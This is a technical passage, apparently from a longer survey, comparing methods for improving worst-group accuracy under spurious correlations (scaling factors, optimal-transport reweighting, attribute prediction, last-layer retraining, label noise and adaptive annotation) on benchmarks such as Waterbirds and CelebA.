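With two classes, only the ratio of the factors matters, so one of them can stay at 1. If the scores are probabilities, a factor of 4 for blond hair makes the network predict "blond" whenever the probability of blond exceeds 20%, instead of 50%. Seo and Han try 401 factors in steps of 5%, from about 1/17,000 to 17,000, and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the held-out data. For more than two classes, they choose the factors one class at a time. The search takes a few seconds and requires no training.

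A larger factor for blond hair makes the network recognize more blond people and mistake more non-blond people for blond. Each factor gives one pair of average and worst-group accuracies, and together the pairs trace a trade-off curve. These are three points on the curve for an ERM network on CelebA:

| Factor chosen to maximize | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
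| Nothing (factor of 1) | 95.5% | 34.5% | 61.0 |
| Average accuracy | 95.8% | 45.0% | 50.8 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 92.2% | 82.1% | 10.1 |

Compared with the unscaled network, the last factor lowers average accuracy by 3.3 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 47.6 points. Seo and Han report 82.8% for the worst group in their main comparison. Just Train Twice reached 75.1% on the worst group and 89.8% on average in the same experiments, so an ordinary network with one well-chosen factor beat it on both. Seo and Han suggest that robust training may often adjust a network's predictions without improving its features. Group DRO does better than the scaled network, with 88.4% on the worst group and 93.2% on average.

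A single factor helps much less on Waterbirds than on CelebA, raising worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 76.3% to 81.6%. On CelebA, the model does poorly on one group, blond men, and favoring the blond class helps that group. Waterbirds has a minority group in each class, so a factor that raises accuracy for waterbirds on land lowers it for landbirds on water.

### One factor or twenty

Seo and Han's second method groups the validation images by feature similarity into 20 clusters and chooses a separate factor for each cluster. A test image gets the factor of the nearest cluster. This raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 89.3%, probably because the clusters partly separate land from water backgrounds. Choosing one factor for each predicted background gives the same accuracy.

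The table gives the mean and standard deviation of both methods' worst-group accuracy on CelebA with smaller validation sets. It also gives the number of blond men that a random subset of each size would contain on average.

| Share of validation set | Blond men | One factor | One factor per cluster |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 182 | 82.8% ± 3.3 | 88.7% ± 0.9 |
| 50% | 91 | 83.3% ± 3.7 | 86.9% ± 2.0 |
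| 10% | 18 | 82.4% ± 4.3 | 84.4% ± 6.3 |
| 1% | 1.8 | 79.2% ± 10.3 | 60.4% ± 14.4 |

With a single factor, a tenth of the data works as well as all of it. At 1%, the mean falls by only 3.6 points, but the standard deviation triples, and a run one standard deviation below the mean would score 69%. Seo and Han call 1% enough to reach high accuracy, which is true on average, but someone with only one sample could get a much lower score. They don't give average accuracy for the smaller sets, so the effect on the accuracy gap is unknown.

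A 1% sample can be useful even though it contains only 1.8 blond men on average, because it also contains about 29 blond women. The original network predicts "blond" too rarely for both women and men, so a factor chosen mainly to correct its errors on women will also correct many of its errors on men.

The large number of candidate factors does little harm, because they can't vary independently. As the factor for blond hair rises, each image switches from "non-blond" to "blond" at some point $t_i$ and never switches back. The measured accuracy on $n$ blond men is therefore

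$$\hat a(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[t_i < s]$$

This is an empirical distribution function, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits its error at all values of $s$ at once:

$$P\Big(\sup_s |\hat a(s)-a(s)| \ge \varepsilon\Big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The right-hand side is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality for a single candidate, so the bound is no looser when searching through 401 factors than when testing one. For four groups and a 5% chance of failure, treating the factors as 401 separate candidates would make $\varepsilon$ about 48% larger.

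Twenty factors don't have this protection. A 1% sample leaves about ten images per cluster, and about 31 blond people across all 20 clusters. Some clusters will contain no blond people, and in those, a factor that labels everyone non-blond gets the highest measured accuracy. The single factor needs little data partly because it lacks the freedom to make use of more, and with the full set the 20 factors beat it by 5.9 points.

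### Weighting training examples by a reference set

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, use held-out examples to compute a weight for every training example. Their method, POTER, has five steps on Waterbirds:

1. Turn each image into a list of features with a network pretrained on ImageNet and not yet trained on the bird task.
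2. Form a reference set from the validation images in the two minority groups, 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on land.
3. Within each class, find the cheapest way to move the training distribution onto the reference distribution, where the cost of matching two images is the squared distance between their features.
4. Give higher weights to training images that fit the reference distribution better.
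5. Rescale the weights so that both classes count equally, cap the largest ones, and train the whole network once by sampling images in proportion to their weights.

The third step is an optimal transport problem. Its solution gives each training image $i$ a number $f_i$, called a dual potential, which measures how the total cost would change if that image had a larger share of the training distribution. An image in an overcrowded region far from the reference set has a high $f_i$. The weight is

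$$w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. On Waterbirds the average weight is 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.3 for landbirds on land, on a scale where equal weighting would give 1.

Closeness to the reference images isn't enough on its own. When Jo and colleagues replaced the dual potentials with each image's distance to its nearest reference images, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 76.7%. Any number of training images can be close to the same few reference images, but in optimal transport they compete for matches because each reference image can be matched to only a fixed share of the training distribution.

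Jo and colleagues then reduced the size of the reference set on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 90.9% with all 599 images, 91.1% with a quarter of them, and 89.8% with a tenth, which would be about 60 images, including 13 waterbirds on land.

The whole method may need more than 60 annotated images, because POTER also uses annotations to choose among eight combinations of settings and to decide which version of the network to keep during training. Jo and colleagues make these choices by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and they say they changed only the reference size. Selection therefore probably still used all 1,199 validation images, including 133 of waterbirds on land. A smaller selection split might have worked as well, as it did for Just Train Twice, but this experiment didn't test that.

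Finding the 60 images also requires annotation, because the reference set contains only minority examples. In data with the same mix as the Waterbirds training set, one would have to annotate about 1,200 random images to find 60 minority examples.

Jo and colleagues also ran POTER with the whole validation set as the reference, ignoring the group annotations and selecting models by average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was still 89.3%, half a point below the result with a tenth of the reference set. They think the relatively balanced Waterbirds validation set probably helped. If POTER loses only 1.6 points with no group annotations, results on Waterbirds can't show much about how many it needs.

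Wrong labels did more damage than missing ones. Jo and colleagues flipped a share of the class labels in the full reference set:

| Labels flipped | Landbirds among images labeled "waterbird" | Worst-group accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 28% | 87.9% |
| 20% | 47% | 85.7% |
| 30% | 60% | 82.5% |

The group sizes explain the second column. The reference set has 3.5 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, so even a small error rate puts many landbirds in the waterbird class. Sixty correctly labeled images gave a better result than 599 with a tenth of the labels wrong. On a fixed budget for POTER, checking the existing labels would probably help more than collecting new ones.

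### Predicting the missing group annotations

An older method needs fewer annotated examples because it uses them to annotate the rest. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to predict the spurious attribute, such as the background in Waterbirds, uses that network to label the whole training set, and then runs Group DRO with the predicted groups.

Half of the annotated examples train the predictor and the other half validate it. The predictor also learns from training images without annotations, by minimizing

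$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{annotated}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(\hat p(x), a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{unannotated}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\max_{a'}\hat p(a'\,|\,x)\ge\tau\}\;\mathrm{CE}(\hat p(x),\hat a(x))\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}$ is the usual classification loss, $a$ is the true attribute, and $\hat a(x)$ is the predictor's best guess. The second term treats a guess as correct if the predictor's confidence is at least $\tau$. Nam and colleagues divide the training set into three parts and label each part with a predictor trained on the other two, so that the predictor doesn't reinforce its own mistakes.

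A single threshold would let the large groups dominate. On CelebA, with 5% of the annotations, 45,897 non-blond women and 712 blond men passed a threshold of 0.95. Nam and colleagues therefore raise the threshold for each larger group until it supplies no more examples than the smallest one. With this change, the predictor recognized 75.7% of blond men as men, up from 67.8%.

| Share of annotations | Waterbirds on land | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Blond men | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA |
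|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 133 | 89.0% | 182 | 89.8% |
| 20% | 27 | 88.9% | 36 | 88.9% |
| 10% | 13 | 88.9% | 18 | 90.0% |
| 5% | 7 | 87.1% | 8 | 86.7% |

Worst-group accuracy barely changes as the annotations are reduced to a tenth. At a twentieth, it falls by 1.9 points on Waterbirds, where Just Train Twice had dropped to 76.0%, and by 3.1 points on CelebA. Average accuracy doesn't fall, so the gap widens from 3.2 to 5.5 points on Waterbirds and from 3.0 to 6.1 on CelebA.

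The two text datasets have larger groups and lose less accuracy. With a twentieth of the annotations, worst-group accuracy falls by 0.1 points on MultiNLI and 0.4 points on CivilComments. Even then, MultiNLI's smallest group would have about 31 annotated examples.

This works partly because recognizing a background is easier than recognizing a bird despite its background. Examples from the large groups are also useful, since an annotated landbird on land helps the predictor learn what land looks like. With a tenth of the Waterbirds annotations, the predictor trained on 58 images. Only six showed waterbirds on land, but about half would have shown land.

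Seo and Han give further evidence that attributes can be easy to learn. They trained a gender predictor for CelebA on 0.1% of the training set, or about 163 images, and it was right 92.6% of the time. Choosing a separate scaling factor for each predicted gender then gave 88.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 89.1% when the predictor was trained on the whole training set. They still chose the factors using the full annotated validation set, so the total number of annotations was higher than 163.

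Examples from the smallest group still matter. A CelebA predictor trained on only a tenth of the annotations recognized 97.0% of blond women as women but only 70.4% of blond men as men.

Group DRO seems to work well even when many annotations are wrong. With a twentieth of the CelebA annotations, the predictor misclassified 7.3% of blond women as men. Because blond women far outnumber blond men, only about 39% of the examples it labels as blond men would be men if its error rates hold for the whole training set. The final classifier still reached 86.7%. Upweighting a group that is 39% blond men is much better than ERM, which trains on about sixteen blond women for every blond man.

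As with POTER, not every setting was chosen using the smallest splits. Nam and colleagues took the final network's learning rate and penalty for both image datasets from Liu and colleagues, who had tuned Just Train Twice on full validation sets.

### Fitting weights to the split

FairIF and Group-robust Sample Reweighting (GSR) also weight individual training examples, but they adjust the weights to improve results on the annotated data. This makes them more sensitive to which examples happen to be in that data.

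*FairIF* (Wang, Wu and He, 2022) trains a network by ERM and estimates how changing each training example's weight would change the network's predictions. It then looks for small weight changes that would give two groups, such as men and women, the same true positive rate and the same true negative rate on the validation set, and retrains the whole network with the new weights.

On CelebA this reduced the difference in accuracy between men and women from 4.54 points to 3.81. That difference isn't the accuracy gap defined earlier, and it is a poor measure of accuracy on blond men, because they are 2% of the men in the test set. The difference in true positive rate, which compares blond men with blond women, fell from 49.8 points to 31.5.

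A small validation set may not be enough for CelebA, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it is. With a random tenth of the validation set, the estimated difference in accuracy between men and women would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is larger than the 0.73-point improvement. The sample would also include only about 18 blond men. If the network recognizes 40% of blond men, the standard error of that rate is 11.5 points, and FairIF would adjust the weights to remove a difference that is partly noise.

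Their theoretical guarantee hides this problem. It bounds the difference in true positive rate on new data, and one of its error terms is

$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $m$ is the size of the whole validation set. For CelebA and a 5% chance of failure, this is 2.9 points. But the true positive rate for men depends only on the 182 blond men. Using 182 for $m$ gives 30 points, and using 18 gives 96.

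GSR, the method of Qiao and colleagues, reweights only a held-out part of the training set and refits only the last layer. This makes it possible to calculate exactly how a small change in an example's weight affects the loss $L_g$ on annotated group $g$:

$$\frac{dL_g}{dw_i} = -\nabla L_g(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss and describes how strongly the layer resists moving in each direction. Leaving it out lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.9% to 87.5%, even though the method used the same annotated data and fit the same number of weights. How well a method uses its examples can therefore matter as much as how many quantities it fits.

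The main GSR experiments all use half of the validation set to guide the weights, so they don't show how few examples would be enough. On Waterbirds, GSR holds out a tenth of the training set and fits the last layer to only about six waterbirds on land, while the annotated half of the validation set has 66 to guide the weights. GSR matches deep feature reweighting's 92.9% there. It scores 87.0% on CelebA, below deep feature reweighting's 88.3%, and is 3.8 points ahead on MultiNLI.

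GSR can still overfit a small set of annotated examples. With a squared penalty, the new last layer is a combination of the reweighted examples' feature vectors, so adjusting hundreds or thousands of example weights gives the method many ways to fit chance patterns in the annotated set.

Errors in the reweighted data matter much less. When Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the class labels in this data, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because GSR gave almost no weight to mislabeled minority examples. They conclude that a limited annotation budget should be spent on improving the quality of the examples used to set the weights, which fits the results for POTER's reference set.

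### Does the number of estimated quantities explain the difference?

Four of these methods have results with a tenth of the annotated data, counting only the reference set for POTER:

| Method and dataset | Numbers computed or fitted | Smallest-group count | Change in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| One factor, CelebA | 1 | 18 | −0.4 |
| One factor per cluster, CelebA | 20 | 18 | −4.3 |
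| POTER, Waterbirds | 4,795 weights | 13 | −1.1 |
| Attribute predictor, Waterbirds | over 23 million parameters | 13 | −0.1 |
| Attribute predictor, CelebA | over 23 million parameters | 18 | +0.2 |

The first two rows support the simple explanation, but the others contradict it. By comparison, Evidential Alignment, which refits the last layer, lost 9.2 points on Waterbirds when its calibration split shrank from half the validation set to a tenth.

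The number of quantities a method estimates is also ambiguous. POTER assigns every training image a weight, but a fixed formula determines all the weights once the reference set and two settings are chosen. FairIF also assigns every image a weight, but it is designed to equalize only two rates. One could describe either method as estimating thousands of quantities or a few.

A method needs fewer held-out examples when its final classifier would change little if a different random sample of the same size were used. Tuning a single factor can only move the classifier along one curve. POTER's formula does not try to reduce errors on the reference images, so it has less opportunity to fit their peculiarities. The attribute predictor has millions of parameters, but pretraining and thousands of unannotated images constrain them, and Group DRO can tolerate many of the predictor's mistakes. A last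 layer fitted to a few dozen images has neither advantage, and only its penalty constrains it.

This account fits the results, but nobody designed these experiments to test it. A fair test would give every method the same small subsets to use for everything, including choosing settings. The comparison between one factor and twenty comes closest, because both methods adjust the same networks on the same dataset. In that comparison, the simpler method needed less data.

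## What if the split does not represent the minority groups?

A large calibration split can still produce a poor classifier if it doesn't represent the minority groups. The split's group proportions may be wrong, as when blond men are 1% of the split but matter as much as any other group in the evaluation. The examples of a group may be too similar, for instance if all the photographs of blond men come from one event. Or the labels may be wrong, so that some images labeled "blond man" show women.

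If the minority group makes up too small a share of the split, misclassifying it adds little to the training loss of the refitted layer. If the group's examples vary too little, the layer can fit those few examples without learning to recognize others. If the group labels are wrong, balancing gives extra weight to the wrong images.

### How a skewed split moves the decision boundary

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, derive each group's accuracy when a last layer is fitted to imbalanced data. A simple case shows how the imbalance harms accuracy.

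Suppose a network gives each image two features. The bird feature $x_1$ averages +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and the background feature $x_2$ averages +1 on water and −1 on land. Both vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. Each minority group makes up 2% of the split and each majority group 48%. A linear layer fitted by least squares then predicts "waterbird" when

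$$x_1 + 0.80\,x_2 > 0$$

The layer uses the background because the background matches the bird in 96% of the images. An average waterbird on land has a score of 1 − 0.80 = 0.20, just above the boundary. The score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+0.80^2} = 1.28$, so the layer classifies only 56% of these birds correctly. An average waterbird on water scores 1.80, and the layer classifies 92% of that group correctly.

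If each minority group has a share $\pi$ of the split, the weight on the background is

$$c = \frac{1-4\pi}{1+8\pi(1-2\pi)}$$

| Share of each minority group | Weight on background | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 0.80 | 56% | 92% |
| 5% | 0.59 | 64% | 91% |
| 10% | 0.37 | 72% | 90% |
| 25% | 0 | 84% | 84% |

On data with the same mix as the split, the skewed layer's average accuracy is 91%, compared with 84% for the balanced layer, but its accuracy gap is 34 points. The formula assumes unlimited data, so collecting more images with the same mix wouldn't help.

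### Varying the composition at a fixed size

LaBonte and colleagues changed the composition of a split while keeping its size fixed. On CelebA they started with 92 images from each of the four groups, then replaced some of the blond men with blond women, which keeps the classes equal. Keeping a quarter of the blond men leaves 92 non-blond women, 92 non-blond men, 161 blond women and 23 blond men. These are the worst-group accuracies:

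| Worst-group data kept | Blond men | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM, no retraining | – | 44.1% | 72.4% | 63.8% | 67.4% |
| 2.5% | 2 | 61.1% | 53.5% | 75.3% | 67.3% |
| 12.5% | 12 | 72.0% | 63.1% | 75.5% | 67.6% |
| 25% | 23 | 78.2% | 73.6% | 75.5% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 46 | 83.7% | 83.2% | 75.8% | 67.9% |
| 100% | 92 | 88.7% | 90.4% | 76.1% | 68.3% |

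The paper reports that the first quarter of the worst-group data accounts for 67% of the gain on average, but its figures for the individual datasets average 56%: 7% on Waterbirds, 76% on CelebA, 95% on CivilComments and 44% on MultiNLI.

Neither average means much, because the datasets behave differently. On CivilComments, nearly all of the gain appears with 2.5% of the worst-group data, so the gain must come from balancing the classes. On MultiNLI, the whole gain is 0.9 points, with a standard deviation of about 2. Class balancing also explains much of the early gain on CelebA, where accuracy rises by 17 points with only two examples of blond men.

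If the split is skewed enough, retraining on it is worse than not retraining. On Waterbirds, the smallest split contained no minority images, and retraining on it lowered worst-group accuracy by 19 points.

Because the total is fixed, the number of blond men and their share fall together, but another result from the same paper helps to separate the two. With 12 blond men, men are about 6% of the blond images, and worst-group accuracy was 72.0%. Half of CelebA's validation set has almost the same share of men among its blond images but about 91 blond men. Class-balanced retraining on it reached 71.1%, so nearly eight times as many blond men made no measurable difference. With 92 blond men and equal groups, worst-group accuracy was 88.7%.

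The rule that the smallest group's count matters most applies to methods that balance the groups, because that count limits their accuracy. When a method balances only the classes, the minority group's share of its class can matter more.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training set and the held-out set, while keeping their sizes constant. Last-layer retraining improved substantially on ERM only when the held-out set had a higher ratio than the training set.

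### Retraining with and without balancing

The effect of balancing depends on which imbalance a dataset has. LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on half of each validation set without balancing, with class balancing and with group balancing. The starting network came from class-balanced training. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Retraining | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
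|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 72.6% | 66.3% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| Unbalanced | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Class-balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Group-balanced | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Even unbalanced retraining helps on Waterbirds because its validation set lacks the spurious correlation. Balancing the classes in that set also balances the groups, so class-balanced and group-balanced retraining give almost the same result.

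CelebA has two imbalances. Only 15% of its validation images show blond people, and only 6% of those are men. Unbalanced retraining brings back the class imbalance that the original training had corrected, which lowers worst-group accuracy by 24 points. Class balancing corrects only the shortage of blond people, while group balancing also corrects the shortage of men among them. Compared with class balancing, group balancing narrows the accuracy gap from 19.9 points to 5.6 and lowers average accuracy by only one point.

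Each text dataset has one main imbalance. In CivilComments, few comments are toxic, but comments with and without identity terms are both common among the toxic ones, so class balancing is nearly enough. MultiNLI's classes are already equal in size, so class balancing changes nothing and only group balancing helps.

Stromberg and colleagues found the same pattern with a different implementation. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 44.3% without balancing, 74.5% with balanced classes and 86.1% with balanced groups. On Waterbirds, the corresponding figures were 87.4%, 91.4% and 92.1%.

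### When balancing fails

*Group Robustness under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a Georgia Tech master's thesis on class imbalance, describes two ways class balancing can fail. Sampling the rare class more often or giving it more weight can make worst-group accuracy collapse. Cutting every class to the size of the smallest can discard minority examples that the model needs.

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports both failures in fully fine-tuned networks. The collapse occurred on CelebA and CivilComments, the datasets with the most unequal classes. The paper attributes it to overfitting, because long training repeats the few minority examples of the rare class many times.

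Discarding data to equalize the classes did harm on Waterbirds. The training set has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, so only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water remain. On CelebA, the same procedure discards only non-blond people, so it keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share from 0.9% to 2.9%.

Discarding images to equalize the classes could cause the same problem in a calibration split. A random sample of 1,200 images with the Waterbirds training mix would contain about 46 landbirds on water, and discarding would leave about 14 of them.

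Mixture balancing is a compromise that discards only some of the larger class and then samples equally from each class. It beat the other three balancing methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA it reduced the collapse but did worse than making the classes equal in size.

Last-layer retraining is less prone to collapse because the features are fixed. Hill and colleagues found that class-balanced retraining could match the best class-balanced ERM result even when it started from a network damaged by poor balancing.

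Equal group sizes aren't always best, either. In their experiments on MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. They explain this with a finding by Qiao and colleagues that the best mix for MultiNLI contains more majority than minority examples.

### Too little variety within a group

Group counts treat every example as equally informative, but similar examples add little. Suppose a split has 50 photographs of blond men, five each of ten men, and the results for photographs of the same man have a correlation of 0.5. For estimating accuracy, a standard formula for clustered samples gives them the value of

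$$\frac{50}{1+(5-1)\times 0.5} \approx 17$$

photographs of different men. The formula doesn't apply directly to retraining, but a layer that sees only ten men can also fit features peculiar to them.

Minority groups may need more varied examples than majority groups. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues found that, within a class, the network's features spread out further for minority groups than for majority groups along the direction of greatest variation. A split with the same number of examples from each group could therefore still represent the minority groups less well.

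Some of LaBonte and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of examples matters as well as the mix of groups. On CelebA, one version of SELF selected a set with 25% blond men and reached 85% worst-group accuracy, while another selected a set with 2% and reached 84%. But selection may explain little of this accuracy, because SELF with randomly chosen images still averaged 80.2%, though with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. SELF also starts from the old layer instead of fitting a new one, which may make it less sensitive to the mix.

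### Removing one group's examples in face recognition

In *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, Brown and Russell (2026) tested what happens when one group becomes scarce in the calibration data. Their methods perform calibration in the usual machine-learning sense, turning the similarity $s$ of two face images into the probability that both show the same person.

The simplest method they tested, Platt scaling, uses one curve for all faces:

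$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Platt scaling has only two parameters, $a$ and $b$. A more flexible linear method also uses the pair's position in the network's feature space, which adds a weight for each feature. A third method corrects the Platt estimate using the pair's position and the density of calibration data around it.

They kept between 100% and 5% of the calibration pairs from the African group and left the test data unchanged. If the dataset's four ethnic groups are equally large, 5% is about 270 pairs. The table gives the African group's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a match, 0 otherwise), so lower scores are better.

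| Pairs kept | Platt scaling | Linear method | Density method |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.0745 | 0.0659 | 0.0745 |
| 50% | 0.0749 | 0.0675 | 0.0764 |
| 25% | 0.0751 | 0.0698 | 0.0791 |
| 10% | 0.0753 | 0.0732 | 0.0834 |
| 5% | 0.0753 | 0.0771 | 0.0876 |

Platt scaling barely changes, since the other groups largely determine its two parameters. The flexible methods' errors grow by about 17%. The linear method is still the best of the three at 10% but falls behind Platt scaling at 5%.

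However, the flexible methods still ranked pairs better. Brown and Russell measured ranking with AUROC, the probability that a matching pair gets a higher score than a non-matching one. With 5% of the pairs, AUROC was 0.964 for the linear method and 0.966 for the density method, compared with 0.962 for Platt scaling. Which method is better at 5% therefore depends on whether a user needs accurate probabilities or a good ranking.

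Neither measure is accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how worst-group accuracy or the accuracy gap would change. The results fit Brown and Russell's statement that their approach needs representative data from every region of the feature space. But removing pairs reduces the group's count, share and variety together, so a test of variety alone would have to keep the number of pairs fixed.

### Wrong labels

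Group balancing is sensitive to errors in the group labels because the majority groups are so much larger than the minority groups. With the mix from the boundary example, 1,000 images include 20 in each minority group and 480 in each majority group. If 5% of the background labels are wrong, 24 waterbirds on water are labeled "waterbird on land", along with 19 of the 20 real ones. Fewer than half of the 43 images with that label belong in the group.

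Balancing then equalizes the labeled groups, not the real ones. Stromberg and colleagues give the resulting true share of each minority group. If $p$ is the error rate and $\pi$ the original share,

$$\pi' = (1-p)\pi + p\left(\tfrac12-\pi\right), \qquad \text{true share} = \frac{(1-p)\pi}{4\pi'} + \frac{p\,\pi}{4\left(\tfrac12-\pi'\right)}$$

where $\pi'$ is the share that the group appears to have. In the example, each minority group ends up with 11% of the balanced data instead of 25%. Its accuracy would be 74%, compared with 56% without balancing and 84% with correct labels. An error rate of 5% thus removes more than a third of the benefit.

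Stromberg and colleagues also flipped group labels in real calibration splits, while keeping the labels in the selection split correct. These are the worst-group accuracies after cutting all labeled groups to equal size:

| Wrong group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 92.1% | 86.1% | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| 5% | 91.7% | 84.1% | 80.4% | 68.0% |
| 10% | 92.1% | 83.0% | 81.1% | 65.9% |
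| 20% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 81.3% | 65.3% |

Waterbirds is unaffected because the backgrounds are already balanced within each class, so swapping background labels doesn't change the mix. The errors affect MultiNLI most. Sentence pairs with negation are 2% of its entailment class, so if 5% of the labels were wrong, about 70% of the examples labeled as that group would lack negation. With 10% errors, group balancing does no better than unbalanced retraining, which gets about 65.4%.

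If the group labels are unreliable, it may be better to do without them. Stromberg and colleagues' method fits a heavily penalized linear model that relies on the spurious feature, then gives more weight to the examples this model misclassifies. It reached 83.5% on CelebA, worse than group balancing with 5% errors but slightly better than group balancing with 10%. The method still uses a correctly annotated selection split to choose its settings.

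Wrong class labels also do harm, as POTER's noisy-label runs showed. Very small validation sets can hide this kind of harm, as in Delzer and Bender's study, where inferred group labels sometimes appeared to work better than correct ones.

### Random and stratified annotation

The obvious remedy for a shortage of minority examples is to annotate more data, but random annotation is an expensive way to find them. Finding 50 blond men in random images with the mix of CelebA's validation set would take about

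$$\frac{50}{182/19{,}867} \approx 5{,}500$$

annotations on average, and about 6,800 for a 95% chance of finding at least 50.

Stratified annotation means choosing how many examples to annotate from each part of the data. If hair color labels already exist, an annotator looking for blond men needs to check gender only in the blond images. Of these 3,056 images, 182 show men, so finding 50 men takes about 840 checks. If both labels exist, a split with 50 images from each of the four groups needs only 200 images.

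A stratified split doesn't have the same group proportions as the population, so computing average accuracy, and therefore the accuracy gap, requires group weights from another source, such as a small random sample.

When no labels exist, a model can search for likely minority examples. This saves annotation but can make the examples less varied, because the search finds the blond men whom the model already recognizes as such. Adding some random images can include blond men the model misses.

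### Adaptive annotation

The hardest group isn't always the rarest, so it may be unclear in advance which group needs more data. Adaptive sampling selects groups as the data comes in. The method in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2020) updates the model at each step with an example from the group on which the model currently does worst.

Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, add an allowance for uncertainty. Each round of their algorithm draws two examples from the chosen group. One joins the training set and the other joins a held-out set for that group, so half of the budget goes to measurement. In the practical version, the next group is the one with the highest value of

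$$\hat L_z + \frac{c_0}{\sqrt{N_z}}$$

where $\hat L_z$ is the loss on the held-out examples of group $z$, $N_z$ is the number of training examples from that group, and $c_0$ is a setting. The second term makes the algorithm return to groups with little data. Without it, sampling often settled on a wrong mix in their simulations, because an early unlucky estimate never got corrected.

They prove that the worst group's loss approaches the best achievable value. Apart from constants and logarithms, the difference is at most

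$$\frac{|Z|}{\pi_{\min}^{1.5}}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

for $n$ examples, where $|Z|$ is the number of groups, $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest share of any group in the ideal mix, and $d$ measures the flexibility of the classifier. Halving the difference therefore takes about four times as much data. They also prove that no sampling method can improve on the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate in general. The guarantee assumes that more data from a group always improves accuracy on it and that the ideal mix gives all groups equal loss.

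On UTKFace, a dataset of face images, adaptive sampling gave clearly higher worst-group accuracy than equal or natural proportions. The worst group was Asian people, who make up 14% of the data. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, adaptive sampling beat equal proportions only with small samples, and natural proportions did about as well as adaptive sampling. The worst group was white men, who already make up 63% of that dataset, and all methods approached the same limit of about 80.5%.

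If a group's accuracy can no longer improve but its loss stays high, the algorithm keeps sampling it and can waste the rest of the budget. To prevent this, Shekhar and colleagues add a term that favors groups whose accuracy is still rising. In a simulation, this left worst-group accuracy about the same but raised the other group's accuracy by four points, which widened the accuracy gap.

Wrong labels can cause similar waste. If many of a group's labels are wrong, its measured loss stays high even for a good model, so the algorithm collects even more examples from that group. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) examines the effect of overlooking biased labels under five sampling strategies, three of them designed to reduce unfairness.

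The guarantee also counts only the examples that the algorithm receives, not the annotations needed to find them. If an annotator has to search at random, finding each blond man in CelebA takes about 109 annotations, and adaptive sampling loses much of its advantage. Adaptive sampling is most useful when group membership is easy to observe and the class label is hard to obtain. Shekhar and colleagues used it to build training sets, so they did not test whether it helps with a calibration split.

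## Is an example worth more in the split or in the training set?

If a dataset has no separate validation set, every example in the calibration split must come from the training set. Moving them is usually worthwhile with a pretrained network, provided the refit corrects an imbalance that the original training left in place. In the most direct test, putting 30% of the training data in the split worked best on three of the four standard datasets. Refitting on examples the network has already seen saves data but works much less well.

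### The cost of moving an example

The network can't learn features from a held-out example, and this loss is proportionally greatest for small groups. Moving ten landbirds on land out of the Waterbirds training set removes 0.3% of that group, while moving ten waterbirds on land removes 18% of theirs. But those ten waterbirds are also the most valuable examples to add to the split, because the smallest group limits the refit.

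Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a scaling law for how a group's loss depends on the training data:

$$\text{loss}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p_g} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q_g} + \delta_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from group $g$ and $n$ is the total. The other symbols are constants estimated for each group, including $\delta_g$, the loss that no amount of data would remove. If $\sigma_g$ equals $\tau_g$ and both exponents are ½, then in a training set like that of Waterbirds, adding one waterbird on land would reduce that group's loss about 800 times as much as adding one landbird on land would.

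The law describes a single training set, but a similar formula can describe the trade. If a share $f$ of $m$ minority examples goes to the split, the error might be roughly

$$A\,[(1-f)m]^{-a} + B\,(fm)^{-a} + C$$

where $A$ measures how much the features depend on minority examples and $B$ measures how much the refit does. The error is lowest when

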